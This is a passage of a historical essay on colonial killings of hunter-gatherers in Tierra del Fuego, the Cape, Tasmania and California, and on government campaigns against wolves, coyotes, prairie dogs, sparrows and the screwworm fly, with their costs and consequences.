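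The company's men also captured Selk'nam. In May 1895 the Salesians, a Catholic missionary order, agreed to take in the captives at their mission on Dawson Island. That July Alexander Cameron, a company manager, and four ranch hands tracked a group that had been cutting fences, fired on them, killed one person and took 164 prisoners. But the governor, Manuel Señoret, sent the prisoners to the town of Punta Arenas instead of the mission. A committee there gave the children away to local families, over the protests of parents who had tried to hide them.

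Most of the Selk'nam sent to the Salesian mission on Dawson Island died there, many of tuberculosis and other infections, and the Salesians closed it in 1911. Missions to other Fuegian peoples were just as dangerous. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, cites an observer's report that every child in a mission village of the neighbouring Yahgan died between 1881 and 1895.

About 4,000 Selk'nam lived in Chile in 1850 and about 100 in 1930, according to Contested Histories, a project on disputed memorials. The historian Harambour dates most of the destruction to the first ten years after the sheep landed. Some families survived, and 1,144 people identified themselves as Selk'nam in Chile's 2017 census.

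### Tasmania and California

Fighting in Tasmania became widespread after 1817, when colonists turned to large-scale sheep farming. In February 1830 Governor George Arthur offered £5 for each Aboriginal adult and £2 for each child whom colonists captured alive. Settlers seeking the reward still killed people. Later that year Arthur sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts, and they caught two Aboriginal people. His envoy George Augustus Robinson, who travelled with Aboriginal companions, persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The government shipped about 200 of them to Flinders Island, and fewer than fifty were still alive when it closed the settlement there in 1847.

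California paid men to kill, usually by the day, and a few towns offered money for scalps or heads. In 1859 the governor commissioned a volunteer company, the Eel River Rangers, to protect ranchers' stock in the north of the state. Its captain reported killing 283 people in less than five months and billed the state for wages and supplies. Hall, the stock manager, worked for a judge who was one of the region's largest landowners. He recruited men willing to kill every Yuki they met, and boasted that he had provoked the conflict himself. The Yuki numbered perhaps 12,000 when settlers arrived in the mid-1850s, and no more than 300 about ten years later.

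### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about how far governments were responsible. The argument began in 1828, when the missionary John Philip accused the Dutch authorities at the Cape of having ordered the extermination of the San in 1774. Donald Moodie, a civil servant, published a collection of official papers to defend the colonists and challenged Philip to prove his claim. Philip had the date wrong, but Moodie's papers for that period stopped in 1776, just before the government gave the order. *The forgotten killing fields* (de Prada-Samper, 2012) quotes a writer who denied that colonists formed regular parties to hunt the San, but admitted that they scarcely considered it a crime to kill some in pursuit.

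Adhikari thinks the order of 1777 mainly approved what farmers were already doing. He gives more weight to the killers' intentions than to the state's, and thinks a weak state made extermination easier by leaving armed settlers to do as they liked. Harambour similarly stresses that no national army led the conquest of Tierra del Fuego. But soldiers did take part. The Guardian Weekly's *Bloody history* (2022) reports that in 1886 the Argentine explorer Ramón Lista, by his own account, ordered his men to shoot 28 Selk'nam, including women and children. The architect Alfredo Thiermann blames an alliance of sheep companies, the Chilean state and missionaries. The state's largest contribution was probably the land grants, since the ranchers could not have fenced the island without them.

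The number of people who died of disease is also uncertain. Adhikari accepts that infections often killed more people than settlers did directly. But he argues that hunger, forced labour and the loss of land made the infections deadlier, so deaths from disease can't be cleanly separated from deaths caused by settlers. Disease was also a convenient explanation. Gigoux (2022), in *Condemned to Disappear*, shows that officials and settlers explained the fall in Selk'nam numbers as the natural dying out of a primitive people, as did the missionaries who were trying to save them.

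The dispute over the word *genocide* is about intent and numbers. Adhikari defines it as the intentional physical destruction of a whole group, or of so much of it that the rest can no longer reproduce themselves biologically or culturally. The anthropologist Miklós Szalay rejects even the word "extermination" for the San. He argues that commandos mainly wanted labour, spared most women and children, and killed 3,000 to 4,000 people in all. On his account, most San survived, but colonists came to call them "Hottentots" and later "Coloureds".

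Szalay's total is almost certainly too low. Adhikari points out that two figures Szalay accepts, 503 deaths in 1774 and 2,504 in a single district in the last ten years of Dutch rule, already add up to more than 3,000. He estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 people were killed and 2,000 to 3,000 captured between 1770 and 1800. The historian Nigel Penn, who wrote the most detailed study of the northern frontier, once described the killing to Adhikari as a "partial genocide", because the commandos kept many women and children alive.

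Szalay's point about labour still limits the comparison with wolves, because a captured child could grow up as a farm servant and stop being an obstacle, whereas a wolf could not. Many farmers wanted the land empty of independent San but did not need every San dead. Under the 1948 UN Genocide Convention, however, forcibly transferring a group's children to another group is also genocide if the aim is to destroy the group.

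### What speech and law did for the victims

Hunter-gatherers could explain why they took sheep, and sometimes they did. In 1777 a San leader named Koerikei, who had learned Dutch while living among the farmers, stood on a cliff out of musket range and shouted down to a commando, "You occupy all the places where eland and other game live." He said he would kill their herdsmen and drive them all away. The commando's leader understood him and repeated his words to a Dutch colonel, but the expeditions continued.

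The abilities that let people bargain also made them more dangerous than wolves. San bands joined together against the farmers, and runaway servants brought them guns. Commandos seldom took San men alive because they expected captives to escape and seek revenge.

Bargaining did the most good at the Cape after Britain took over the colony in 1795. The new governor, George Macartney, wanted to end an expensive war. In 1798 he asked farmers to give the San sheep and goats, an idea he got from two frontier officials, and closed a region called Bushmanland to settlers. His government also encouraged missions and threatened to prosecute farmers who attacked the San. Official commandos killed 2,480 San in the last ten years of Dutch rule and 367 in the next ten. The records leave out many killings, and fewer San were left to kill, but the drop is large enough to be evidence that the new policies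 helped.

The improvement did not last in Bushmanland. Farmers ignored its boundary, and in the 1850s they found that merino sheep could live in the semi-desert. They then massacred many of the remaining San bands. Louis Anthing, a magistrate, went there to investigate and reported in 1863 that no more than 500 San were left. He asked for a reserve and a local court, but the government was unwilling to pay for them and later dismissed him.

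Missions offered some San a temporary refuge. Three San leaders travelled to Cape Town in 1799 to ask for one. Missionaries opened eight for the San over the next forty years, but all of them closed. The governor shut two of the more successful ones in 1817 after farmers complained.

Courts did even less. In November 1895 a Santiago newspaper published an eyewitness account of the treatment of Selk'nam prisoners in Punta Arenas, and an appeal court demanded an explanation the next day. The judge took statements from more than 150 people but from no Selk'nam, although the missionaries offered to help interpret, and he never questioned the governor. Braun paid bail for Cameron and his four men, and the case ended in acquittal. In California, an 1850 law prevented courts from convicting a white man on the testimony of Indians.

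In two of the four cases, the Cape and Tasmania, officials clearly reduced the killing, but most of the Tasmanians they brought in died in exile. Hunter-gatherers did better where farmers wanted their labour or had little to gain from their land. Bechuanaland, now Botswana, had hardly any market for cattle, and colonial institutions there did more to protect hunter-gatherers, who mostly faced paternalism instead of mass killing. In Western Australia, farmers needed Aboriginal workers. But being useful did not reliably protect hunter-gatherers. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the colonial government pursued genocidal policies against some of them during an acute labour shortage.

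## The United States government's campaign against wolves and prairie dogs, 1905 to 1945

In 1905 the United States Forest Service began paying trappers to kill wolves on the national forests, where ranchers grazed cattle and sheep. Its chief, Gifford Pinchot, needed the ranchers' goodwill because he wanted them to accept grazing permits and fees. He turned for advice on wolves to the Bureau of Biological Survey, a small office in the Department of Agriculture. Its staff had spent twenty years mapping where animals lived and working out which ones helped or harmed farmers.

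The Bureau's naturalist Vernon Bailey spent the spring of 1906 in the cattle country of Wyoming and New Mexico. In *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves*, Bailey (1907) admitted that nobody could count the cattle that wolves killed, because ranchers seldom found a fresh carcass and a mountain lion or a thief might have taken a missing calf. So he relied mostly on what ranchers told him. A manager in New Mexico put his losses at 10 per cent of the herd, and another cattleman thought wolves cost Wyoming a million dollars a year.

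Bailey himself estimated that the four wolves that regularly crossed a mesa in New Mexico's Gila forest each killed a calf, yearling or cow every three days, or about a hundred a year. At $10 a calf, a wolf cost the ranchers $1,000 a year.

Bailey's figures for Wyoming suggest that the estimate of a hundred cattle a year per wolf was too high. He thought about forty adult wolves lived in the upper Green River Valley. At that rate, they would have killed about 1,000 cattle in three months. Stockmen around Cora and Pinedale, in the valley, counted 30 dead between April and the end of June 1905. They covered only part of the valley and must have missed many carcasses, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Still, Bailey had good evidence that the wolves lived on livestock. He examined their dung in about fifty places near Big Piney, and nine-tenths of it was mainly cattle or horse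 hair.

Bailey advised ranchers to build wolf-proof fences around their winter pastures and to stop relying on bounties. Men had boasted to him that they knew where the dens were but were letting the pups grow up, because an adult earned a higher bounty. He wrote that the cheapest and surest method was to kill the pups in the den. Wolves hunt at night, so a rider looking for a den should follow an evening track backwards and a morning track forwards. Most dens were large enough for a man to crawl into and pull the pups out of crevices with a hook on a stick. At one of the dens Bailey watched, the male came within rifle range while trying to lure him away.

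He recommended traps and strychnine for older wolves. Strychnine is bitter and wolves often spat it out, so he told ranchers to seal it in a gelatin capsule and push the capsule into a lump of suet. He did not expect anyone to exterminate wolves on the western range soon.

### Hunters on a salary

In 1907 a congressman named Wadsworth tried to abolish the Bureau of Biological Survey, arguing that other offices already did much of its work. *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey, 1885-1940* (Mastroni, 2012) describes how the Bureau's leaders responded by playing down pure research and offering services with an obvious cash value. One of these was killing predators, which won them the support of the livestock industry. Congress paid for experiments in 1914. According to Oregon State University Extension Service's *Predator Control*, it voted $125,000 for 1915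 for work on wolves, prairie dogs and other animals harmful to livestock. The Bureau used part of the money to hire trappers.

The Bureau's officials had decided that paying hunters salaries would work better than paying bounties. In an Oregon newspaper in 1917, the Bureau's chief inspector for Oregon and Washington called bounties an inefficient way to exterminate predators (Binus 2005). A bounty hunter gives up when wolves become scarce, but a salaried hunter earns the same however few he kills. The government also kept and sold the skins, so a salaried hunter gained nothing by sparing a female so that she could have pups the next year.

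In 1922 the Bureau had 150 hunters, who earned $75 to $150 a month and had to feed themselves and their horses from that pay. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (1922) told newspapers about the patience of one hunter who had long failed to catch an old female wolf. She had lost a foot in a trap and would not touch poisoned bait. He took his bedding to a water hole and slept there every night until he shot her, ten feet from his bed. A private hunter could not have afforded to do that for an ordinary bounty.

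The hunters relied mainly on poison to kill coyotes. In autumn they led worn-out horses and burros on to the high range, killed them, and pushed bits of poisoned fat into deep cuts in the flesh. The cold preserved these *poison stations* until spring, when the hunters were supposed to destroy what was left before the herds and their dogs came back. Two men laid a 300-mile line of stations in about five weeks, using twenty animals as bait, and found forty dead coyotes at the first two. The hunters put out more than 1.2 million baits that year.

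Ranchers had mostly killed predators near their own herds, but federal trappers also went into remote country. They were now ordered to eliminate predators rather than just reduce their numbers. In a 1920 report quoted in the National Wildlife Federation's *Changing Times for the Gray Wolf*, the Bureau's New Mexico district called for an organised effort against wolves in every state with suitable habitat "until the last animal is taken". The forester Aldo Leopold campaigned to rid New Mexico of its last predators, though he later changed his mind.

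Rangers also killed wolves in Yellowstone National Park, where nobody ranched, mainly to protect elk and other game. In a 1978 report for the National Park Service, John Weaver counted at least 136 wolves killed there between 1914 and 1926, 80 of them pups. The last two died in October 1926. Later visitors occasionally reported a wolf, but the park no longer had a breeding population.

Wolves were already scarce across the West when the Bureau started. In its first six years, its hunters and their state partners killed 3,630 wolves and 133,604 coyotes. The yearly figures below come from the Bureau's 1918 report, as quoted in High Country News' *Looking back on a century of poisoning predators*, and from later government announcements.

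| Year | Wolves | Coyotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 849 | 20,241 |
| 1921 | 594 | 24,258 |
| 1925 | 352 | 37,255 |
| 1945 | 1,365 | 102,979 |

The table leaves out many poisoned coyotes that nobody found. For 1925 the Biological Survey (1925) guessed that poison had killed about twice as many coyotes as its hunters had counted. Most of the animals in the 1945 wolf figure were probably red wolves, a smaller southern species, or their crosses with coyotes, so the figure doesn't mean that grey wolves had recovered. By then the only sizeable population of grey wolves south of Canada was in northern Minnesota.

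### What the killing cost, and what it saved

In *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* (1921), the U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated that each wolf or mountain lion did $1,000 of damage a year, each stock-killing bear $500, and each coyote or bobcat $50. The wolf figure matches Bailey's guess about four animals in New Mexico. At these rates, the predators that government hunters killed in the 1921 fiscal year would have done about $2.1 million of damage a year. That year's whole campaign, against rodents as well as predators, cost $1,345,220 (U.S. Department of Agriculture, 1921).

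A year later the Department announced that its hunters had saved ranchers more than $4 million by killing about 80,000 predators. Some 50,000 of these were coyotes that the hunters had not found but assumed they had poisoned. At $50 each, those coyotes would account for $2.5 million, roughly half the saving. The estimate also holds only if no other coyote moved in or was born to replace a dead one. The Department said predators had cost stockmen $20 million to $30 million a year before the campaign, but most of the evidence for such totals came from stockmen.

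Killing wolves may have been worth the expense even if the figure of $1,000 a year was ten times too high. Suppose a wolf and its descendants would have killed $100 worth of cattle a year indefinitely. At 5 per cent interest, that loss has a present value of $2,000. A hunter earning $100 a month could spend more than a year killing the last wolf in a district, and his wages would still be less than the loss. Ranchers paid only part of those wages, so they had good reason to ask for a hunter even where the hunt cost more than it saved.

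### Prairie dogs

The prairie dog is a ground squirrel that eats grass and lives in large colonies of burrows on the Great Plains. In *The prairie dog of the Great Plains*, C. Hart Merriam (1902), the Bureau's first chief, estimated that there were five billion of them on 700 million acres, including one colony in Texas that covered 25,000 square miles. He calculated that 256 prairie dogs ate as much as one cow, which would mean they were eating enough to feed nearly 20 million cattle. He may have made his estimate when their numbers were at a peak, after people had killed many of their predators and put cattle on the plains.

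The ranchers' complaint was reasonable, since prairie dogs and cattle eat many of the same plants. W. B. Bell, a biologist at the Bureau, estimated in "Death to the Rodents" (1920) that native rodents caused yearly losses of $150 million in crops and another $150 million in pasture. He cited experiments in which grass grew knee-high on a plot his colleagues had cleared of prairie dogs and kept clear, while prairie dogs on the land next to it cropped the grass to the ground.

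Prairie dogs were much easier to poison than wolves because they stay in their colonies, their burrows are easy to see, and they eat grain. The Bureau soaked oats in strychnine and showed farmers how to scatter them, at a cost of 4 to 10 cents an acre. The Bureau and its partners treated 6.2 million acres for prairie dogs and ground squirrels in 1916 and 19.2 million in 1920. Over those five years they treated about 64 million acres, or 100,000 square miles, though much of that was in North Dakota, where the target was ground squirrels. In 1920 more than 132,000 farmers and stockmen took part, using over four tons of strychnine. On one half-section of 320 acres they picked up 1,872 dead prairie dogs, which by Merriam's ratio would have eaten as much as seven cows.

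Landowners had an incentive to clear whole districts, because prairie dogs returned to cleared land from neighbours' property or the public range. Bell reported that the 1920 campaign saved more than $11 million in crops and grass, a figure he took largely from farmers' own statements. Those savings would be about eight times the cost of the following year's campaign against rodents and predators together.

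Bell's plots measured how much grass prairie dogs removed, but not the effect on the cattle's weight. The range scientist Justin Derner and his colleagues later weighed steers on Colorado pastures with and without prairie dogs. Compared with a pasture without colonies, the steers' weight gain was worth about 5 per cent less when colonies covered a fifth of the pasture and about 14 per cent less when they covered three-fifths. The ranchers were right that prairie dogs cost them money, but the percentage lost was far smaller than the percentage of pasture the colonies covered. Prairie dogs keep the grass short and young, which makes it more nutritious, and cattle in Kansas preferred to graze on the colonies. Vermeire, Heitschmidt and colleagues (2004), in *The Prairie Dog Story*, found that opinions about the animal's ecological role had become polarised.

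#### The black-footed ferret

The black-footed ferret, a member of the weasel family, eats almost nothing but prairie dogs and lives in their burrows. Nobody was trying to get rid of it, but poison and ploughing removed prairie dogs from all but a few per cent of the land they once occupied. Plague, which ships had brought to North America, killed many of the rest. Biologists thought the ferret was extinct after the last captive one died in 1979. In 1981 a ranch dog in Wyoming brought home a dead ferret, which led biologists to a surviving colony. Disease struck that colony too, and by early 1987 biologists had caught the last 18 animals to breed them in captivity. Almost all the ferrets alive today descend from seven of these. Biologists have been returning ferrets to the plains since 1991, but only a few hundred live in the wild.

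### An agency that needed coyotes

From 1918 the Bureau worked with states, counties and livestock associations. It supplied the hunters' equipment, and its partners supplied most of the money, usually by taxing livestock. Dunlap (1984), in *Values for Varmints*, reports that by the mid-1920s their contributions made up a quarter of the Bureau's budget. By then wolves, bears and mountain lions were so scarce that only the coyote was numerous enough to justify the spending. The Bureau had once defended coyotes for eating rodents, but it now seldom mentioned this. Academic zoologists had been its closest allies, but the woolgrowers, who were paying, now mattered more.

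At the 1924 meeting of the American Society of Mammalogists in Boston, some zoologists objected that the Bureau was exterminating predators rather than controlling them, and that some local subspecies might already be gone. Poison also killed valuable fur animals, and the zoologists argued that rodents would multiply without predators. The Bureau's Edward Goldman replied that large predators "no longer have a place in our advancing civilization". He said they would survive in Canada and Mexico, and that the Bureau was only hastening what ranchers had been doing for decades.

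Bell presented figures on the stomach contents of dead animals, and the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1924) passed them to the press. About a third of the 36,589 items from coyotes came from domestic animals. In bobcats, half the items were rodents and only a sixth were livestock or poultry. Critics pointed out in 1930 that many of the coyotes had died after eating poisoned bait made from the flesh of livestock, so the method exaggerated how much livestock coyotes killed. The figures also depended largely on trappers' observations, which the Bureau's own food-habits laboratory would not accept.

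The mammalogists could not prove their case either. In January 1927 mice spread out of a dry lake bed in Kern County, California, where the Bureau had killed predators two years earlier. They overran houses and shops, and so many died on the roads that the surface became slippery. Raymond Hall, a zoologist from Berkeley, blamed the killing of predators. Stanley Piper of the Bureau blamed long grass and plentiful food. Few biologists had studied how predators affect the numbers of their prey, and neither man had the data to settle the question.

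In 1928 a committee of the society, with two government members and three academics, agreed only that predators had some value and deserved refuges. In a separate report, the academics accused the livestock industry of waging an extermination campaign based on false data, with the Bureau's help. Paul Redington, the Bureau's chief, answered that livestock needed immediate protection and that research could continue alongside the killing. He also told his staff to stop using the word "extermination", though he had used it in front of Congress a year earlier.

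Two years later 148 scientists signed a petition that accused the Bureau of endangering all carnivorous mammals. They were arguing for the coyote, on economic grounds. Brazier Howell, the anatomist who organised the petition, said the signers were not defending wolves or mountain lions, which he called "truly killers". Olaus Murie, a biologist who had worked for the Bureau, later wrote that deep down they had cared about the coyote for its own sake but had not thought this through. If he was right, they thought people would listen only to an argument about money.

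The woolgrowers were more persuasive. With their support, the Bureau asked for a million dollars a year for ten years, promising that it could then cut its spending permanently. In March 1931 Congress authorised up to that sum each year until 1941 for the "eradication, suppression, or bringing under control" of wolves, coyotes, prairie dogs and other harmful animals (U.S. Congress, 1931). In that year's budget, the Bureau spent $404,062 on poison and allotted $35,752 to research on control methods.

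A month after the law passed, Redington and Young (1931), in *Information for the Guidance of Field Men and Cooperators*, told field staff that the Bureau was "not embarked upon a general extermination program". It might eradicate a harmful animal locally, they wrote, but would not wipe out any species. They also allowed poison only where the need was urgent and told hunters to keep it away from woods and streams where fur animals lived. By then their statement about extermination was accurate for the law and the coyote, but the hunters had already removed wolves from nearly all of the West.

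Spending continued after the ten years ended. The Bureau's successor, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1945), reported that government hunters and their partners had taken 112,451 predators in the past fiscal year, despite a wartime shortage of hunters and vehicles, and had treated 11.5 million acres for field rodents. In 1930 critics had accused the Bureau's men of "drumming up" business, and a 1967 letter repeated the complaint. Ranchers who lost lambs wanted a hunter, the hunter wanted his wages, and neither had a reason to report that coyotes were no longer a problem. These incentives are enough to explain the continued spending, even if no one lied about the damage. The 1931 law, as amended, is still one of the two main legal bases for federal wildlife control, according to APHIS's *Legal Authorities of Wildlife Services* (2026).

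### Why the coyote survived

Between 1915 and 1945 the programme killed about 1.67 million coyotes by its own count. Coyotes still spread from the plains and deserts of the West, where they had mainly lived, and eventually reached Alaska, the Atlantic coast and Central America.

Coyotes withstood the killing better than wolves in large part because of how they breed. Usually only one pair in a wolf pack has pups. If a pack of eight raises five pups, it shrinks when hunters kill more than five of the thirteen wolves in a year, or about 40 per cent. Coyotes ordinarily live in pairs or small families, and where people kill many of them, more of the young females breed and their litters tend to be larger. If a hundred coyotes form fifty pairs and each pair has six pups, hunters must kill three hundred of the four hundred, or 75 per cent, just to bring the number back to a hundred. Both examples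 leave out deaths from other causes, but they show why a level of killing that wiped out wolves could leave coyotes as common as before.

Coyotes also depend less on large prey. They eat rabbits, mice, carrion, insects and fruit, so they could live where ranchers had removed the deer or guarded the sheep, and later in suburbs. A coyote pair with a small territory is harder to find than a wolf pack that uses the same trails for months. The Bureau's hunters looked for dens of both species, but Bailey noted that coyote dens usually had to be dug out with a spade.

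Government hunters also helped coyotes by removing wolves, which chase and kill coyotes. Coyotes took over much of the country the wolves had lost, and hunting them kept the government hunters employed.

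## Campaigns against crop and cattle pests, from sparrows to gene drives

During the first half of the twentieth century, governments in southern Africa shot huge numbers of wild animals to get rid of the tsetse fly. The tsetse feeds on blood and transmits single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness in people and nagana, a wasting disease, in cattle. Antelope, buffalo and warthogs carry the parasites without falling ill. In the 1890s rinderpest, a cattle plague, killed most of the region's cattle and much of its game, and the tsetse disappeared from large areas because it had too little to feed on. Officials later shot game to starve the fly in the same way.

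Antelope harmed ranchers only indirectly, by feeding tsetse flies that carried a parasite that killed cattle. To control the flies, government hunters in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, killed more than half a million animals between the 1920s and about 1960, mostly in strips of bush along the edge of the farmland. In South Africa, hunters shot tens of thousands around the Umfolozi reserve in the 1940s, though they spared its white rhinos.

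Shooting game pushed back the tsetse fly where hunters kept it up. But in the 1950s scientists tested the blood inside the flies and found most of it came from a few species, such as warthog, bushpig, kudu and bushbuck. The flies hardly ever bit impala or zebra, so hunters had killed a great many of those animals needlessly. After the Second World War, aircraft sprayed Zululand with the insecticide DDT and cleared the fly by the early 1950s, which removed the reason for shooting game there.

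### China's sparrows

In 1955 Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture when farmers told him that sparrows ate their grain. He added sparrows to rats, flies and mosquitoes on a list of four pests for the country to eliminate within seven years. The other three spread disease, and only sparrows were listed for harming crops.

The Four Pests campaign began in earnest in 1958, as part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to collectivise farming and industrialise China at high speed. Sparrows were the easiest of the four to attack, so local governments started with them. Millions of state employees and volunteers tore down nests, broke eggs and killed chicks. Some people shot at the birds with slingshots. Others beat pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. A Polish newspaper later reported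 that sparrows had taken refuge at Poland's embassy in Beijing, whose staff would not let the crowd in. People drummed around the embassy for two days, and the Poles then had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

Unlike a bounty, this method had no natural stopping point, because a crowd covering a whole city at once left even the last sparrows with nowhere to rest. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of two billion sparrows killed within two years. Officials had good reason to exaggerate their counts, but sparrows clearly became very rare.

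Chinese biologists had warned against the campaign. Adult sparrows eat grain, especially in winter, but in spring and summer they catch insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of their chicks' diet. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the government that Frederick the Great had tried to rid Prussia of sparrows in 1744, suffered plagues of insects, and then had to import sparrows to replace them. Zhu asked for more research first, but Mao went ahead without it.

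In 1959 insects spread through the Chinese countryside and stripped the leaves from trees in many large cities. That November Zhang Jinfu, party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report with detailed figures on what sparrows eat. In March 1960 Mao decided that people should stop killing sparrows and that bedbugs should replace them on the list of pests. The government then reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues could not find formal proof of the purchase.

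#### What the killing cost

The famine in China between 1959 and 1961 was the worst in recorded history, killing an estimated 16.5 million to 45 million people. Historians have long suspected that the loss of the sparrows made it worse, and Frank and colleagues tried to measure by how much.

Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so the researchers used modern birdwatchers' records to score each county on how well its climate, soil and elevation suit the birds. They took harvests and deaths from county histories that local committees compiled in the 1990s, when officials no longer had production targets to meet. Killing every sparrow should have little effect in a county that never had many. So if sparrows had been protecting the crops, harvests in sparrow-rich and sparrow-poor counties should have followed similar trends until 1957 and then diverged.

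Between 1958 and 1961, a county that scored one standard deviation higher than another for sparrow suitability, a fairly typical gap, lost an additional 5.3 per cent of its rice harvest and 8.7 per cent of its wheat. Locusts do less damage to sweet potatoes because they grow underground, and the counties better suited to sparrows grew more of them, particularly after the government allowed farmers to plant them on private plots in 1960.

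State grain collectors made the losses worse by raising their demands on the sparrow-rich counties, probably because the government expected harvests to improve once the birds were dead. They did not adjust to the smaller harvests until 1961. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still praising the campaign for increasing yields. That year, an increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 3.3 more deaths per thousand people, when the average county lost 33.9 per thousand.

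Frank and colleagues estimate that, across the counties, the killing of sparrows caused the loss of about 27 million tonnes of rice and wheat, roughly a fifth of the harvest lost in the famine. They also attribute nearly two million deaths to it, or 6.5 per cent of the famine's deaths. They doubt that the loss of the birds would have killed so many people if the state had taken less grain.

The evidence on harvests is fairly persuasive, but it has gaps. Nobody recorded insect outbreaks county by county, so the researchers had to infer that killing sparrows led to more insects eating crops. Places that suit sparrows also suit rats, flies and mosquitoes, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the four campaigns, though killing the other three pests should have helped farmers if it had any effect. The Great Leap Forward was also disrupting farming everywhere at the time, but the researchers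 found much the same result after accounting for steel production, farm machinery and the suitability of the land for each crop. They also call the house sparrow China's dominant species, but the tree sparrow is the common sparrow on most Chinese farmland. This may not matter much, because the two birds like similar places.

The figure of two million deaths is much less certain. A comparison between counties shows only that some did worse than others, so to get a national total the researchers had to assume that the damage rises in a straight line from zero in a county with no sparrows. When they used the full range of scores and took 1958 to 1961 together, they could not distinguish the effect on deaths from zero. The effect was clear only when they looked at 1960 alone or compared the high-scoring half of counties with the low-scoring half.

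Mao's government spared sparrows after learning, too late, that they were useful, just as people tolerate bees because they are useful.

### Releasing sterile males

In the United States, meanwhile, government scientists had found a way to attack one insect, the New World screwworm, without harming any other animal. The screwworm is a fly about the size of a housefly. The female lays her eggs in a wound, even one as small as a tick bite, or in the navel of a newborn calf. The larvae burrow into the living flesh and eat it, and an untreated animal can die within two weeks. Where the flies are numerous, they can infest every newborn animal's navel. Cattle shipments helped spread them across the southern states in the early twentieth century.

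Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), thought sterile males could be used against screwworms because a female generally mates only once. If her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch. In 1947 Knipling visited a government laboratory in Kerrville, Texas, and proposed experiments on the idea (Bushland, Lindquist and Knipling, 1955, *Eradication of screw-worms through release of sterilized males*). His colleagues found that a dose of radiation given to the pupae could sterilize the flies and still leave them able to fly and mate.

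Knipling (1955) set out the theory in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*. In his example, a district has one million wild males and one million wild females, and an aircraft releases two million sterile males in every generation. Two-thirds of the males are then sterile, so only a third of the females have offspring. In the next generation, another two million sterile males compete with only 333,333 wild ones.

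| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males released | Chance that a female's mate is fertile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 43 |
| 4 | 1,107 | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,808 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | | |

An insecticide that killed two-thirds of the flies in every generation would leave more than 12,000 females at the same point. Poison applied at a steady rate kills the same share each time, and hunters do worse as their prey becomes scarcer. Sterile males work better as wild flies become rare, because they seek out females themselves and have fewer wild males to compete with.

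The example assumes that every female mates once, that sterile and wild males mix evenly, and that no fertile flies come in from outside. It also assumes that sterile males are as good as wild ones at finding and winning mates, a condition also given in the screwworm manual of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The most generous assumption is that each fertile mating produces just one surviving daughter, so the population would stay level if nobody interfered.

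Insects with plenty of food can multiply much faster than that. *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* has a table in which releasing nine million sterile males per generation wipes out a population of a million males and a million females in five generations. The figures imply that each female with a fertile mate leaves five daughters. With only two million sterile males, the population would grow to about 1.7 million females in the first generation. When insects can multiply fivefold, their numbers fall only if sterile males outnumber wild males by more than four to one. It therefore helps to start releases after winter or insecticide has reduced the wild population.

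Knipling's colleagues tried the method in 1954 on Curaçao, a Caribbean island off Venezuela where screwworms infested the goats. The island was small, and few flies were likely to reach it across the sea. Aircraft dropped sterile flies every week, and the screwworms were gone within months. In the late 1950s a factory in Florida bred about 50 million flies a week, and the campaign cleared the south-eastern states of screwworms by 1959.

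Screwworms were harder to eradicate in the Southwest because flies kept coming in from Mexico. USDA declared the United States free of self-sustaining screwworm populations in 1966, but Texas kept having outbreaks and was not declared free until 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2025) cites a USDA estimate that a 1976 outbreak in Texas cost livestock producers $732 million in 2024 prices. American and Mexican officials had set up a joint commission in 1972 to push the fly south, and later programmes pushed it through Central America to the Darién Gap, the forest where Panama meets Colombia. Aircraft kept dropping sterile flies there every week to stop screwworms from returning from South America.

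The United States was the richest country in the world when the campaign began, so it was not acting out of desperation, and its wealth paid for the factories and aircraft. Prosperity made it easier for Americans to tolerate wolves, but it also enabled them to remove an insect from half a continent.

### The fly comes back

For about a decade, the United States paid some $20 million a year for its share of the barrier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). At 5 per cent interest, paying that forever is equivalent to paying $400 million today. This was cheap compared with the damage the fly could do, as long as the barrier held.

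In 2022 inspectors found 621 screwworm cases in the barrier zone, the most since Panama declared itself free of the fly in 2006. The fly got past the barrier early in 2023 and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. On 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed a case in a calf in Zavala County, Texas.

No government has publicly explained why the barrier failed. USDA pointed out that the number of cattle in Darién had doubled since 2006, to 133,000, which gave the fly many more places to breed. It also mentioned poor supplies for the fly factory and ranchers who did not know how to treat wounds. Some researchers suspect that the factory strain may be bad at courting wild females after many generations in trays, in which case two million sterile males might be only as effective as one million or fewer.

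Once the fly had escaped, there were not enough sterile flies to stop it. In the 1980s a factory in southern Mexico could produce about 500 million a week, but officials closed it after the opening of a factory in Panama, which makes about 100 million a week. The Congressional Research Service reports that USDA committed about $1 billion of emergency money to the outbreak between late 2023 and May 2026, as much as the barrier would have cost in fifty years. Most of the money went to a new factory in southern Texas, which could eventually make 300 million a week. According to Bloomberg Government's *US's Screwworm Fix Is Still a Year Away, Risking More Spread* (2026), the factory will not start work until November 2027.

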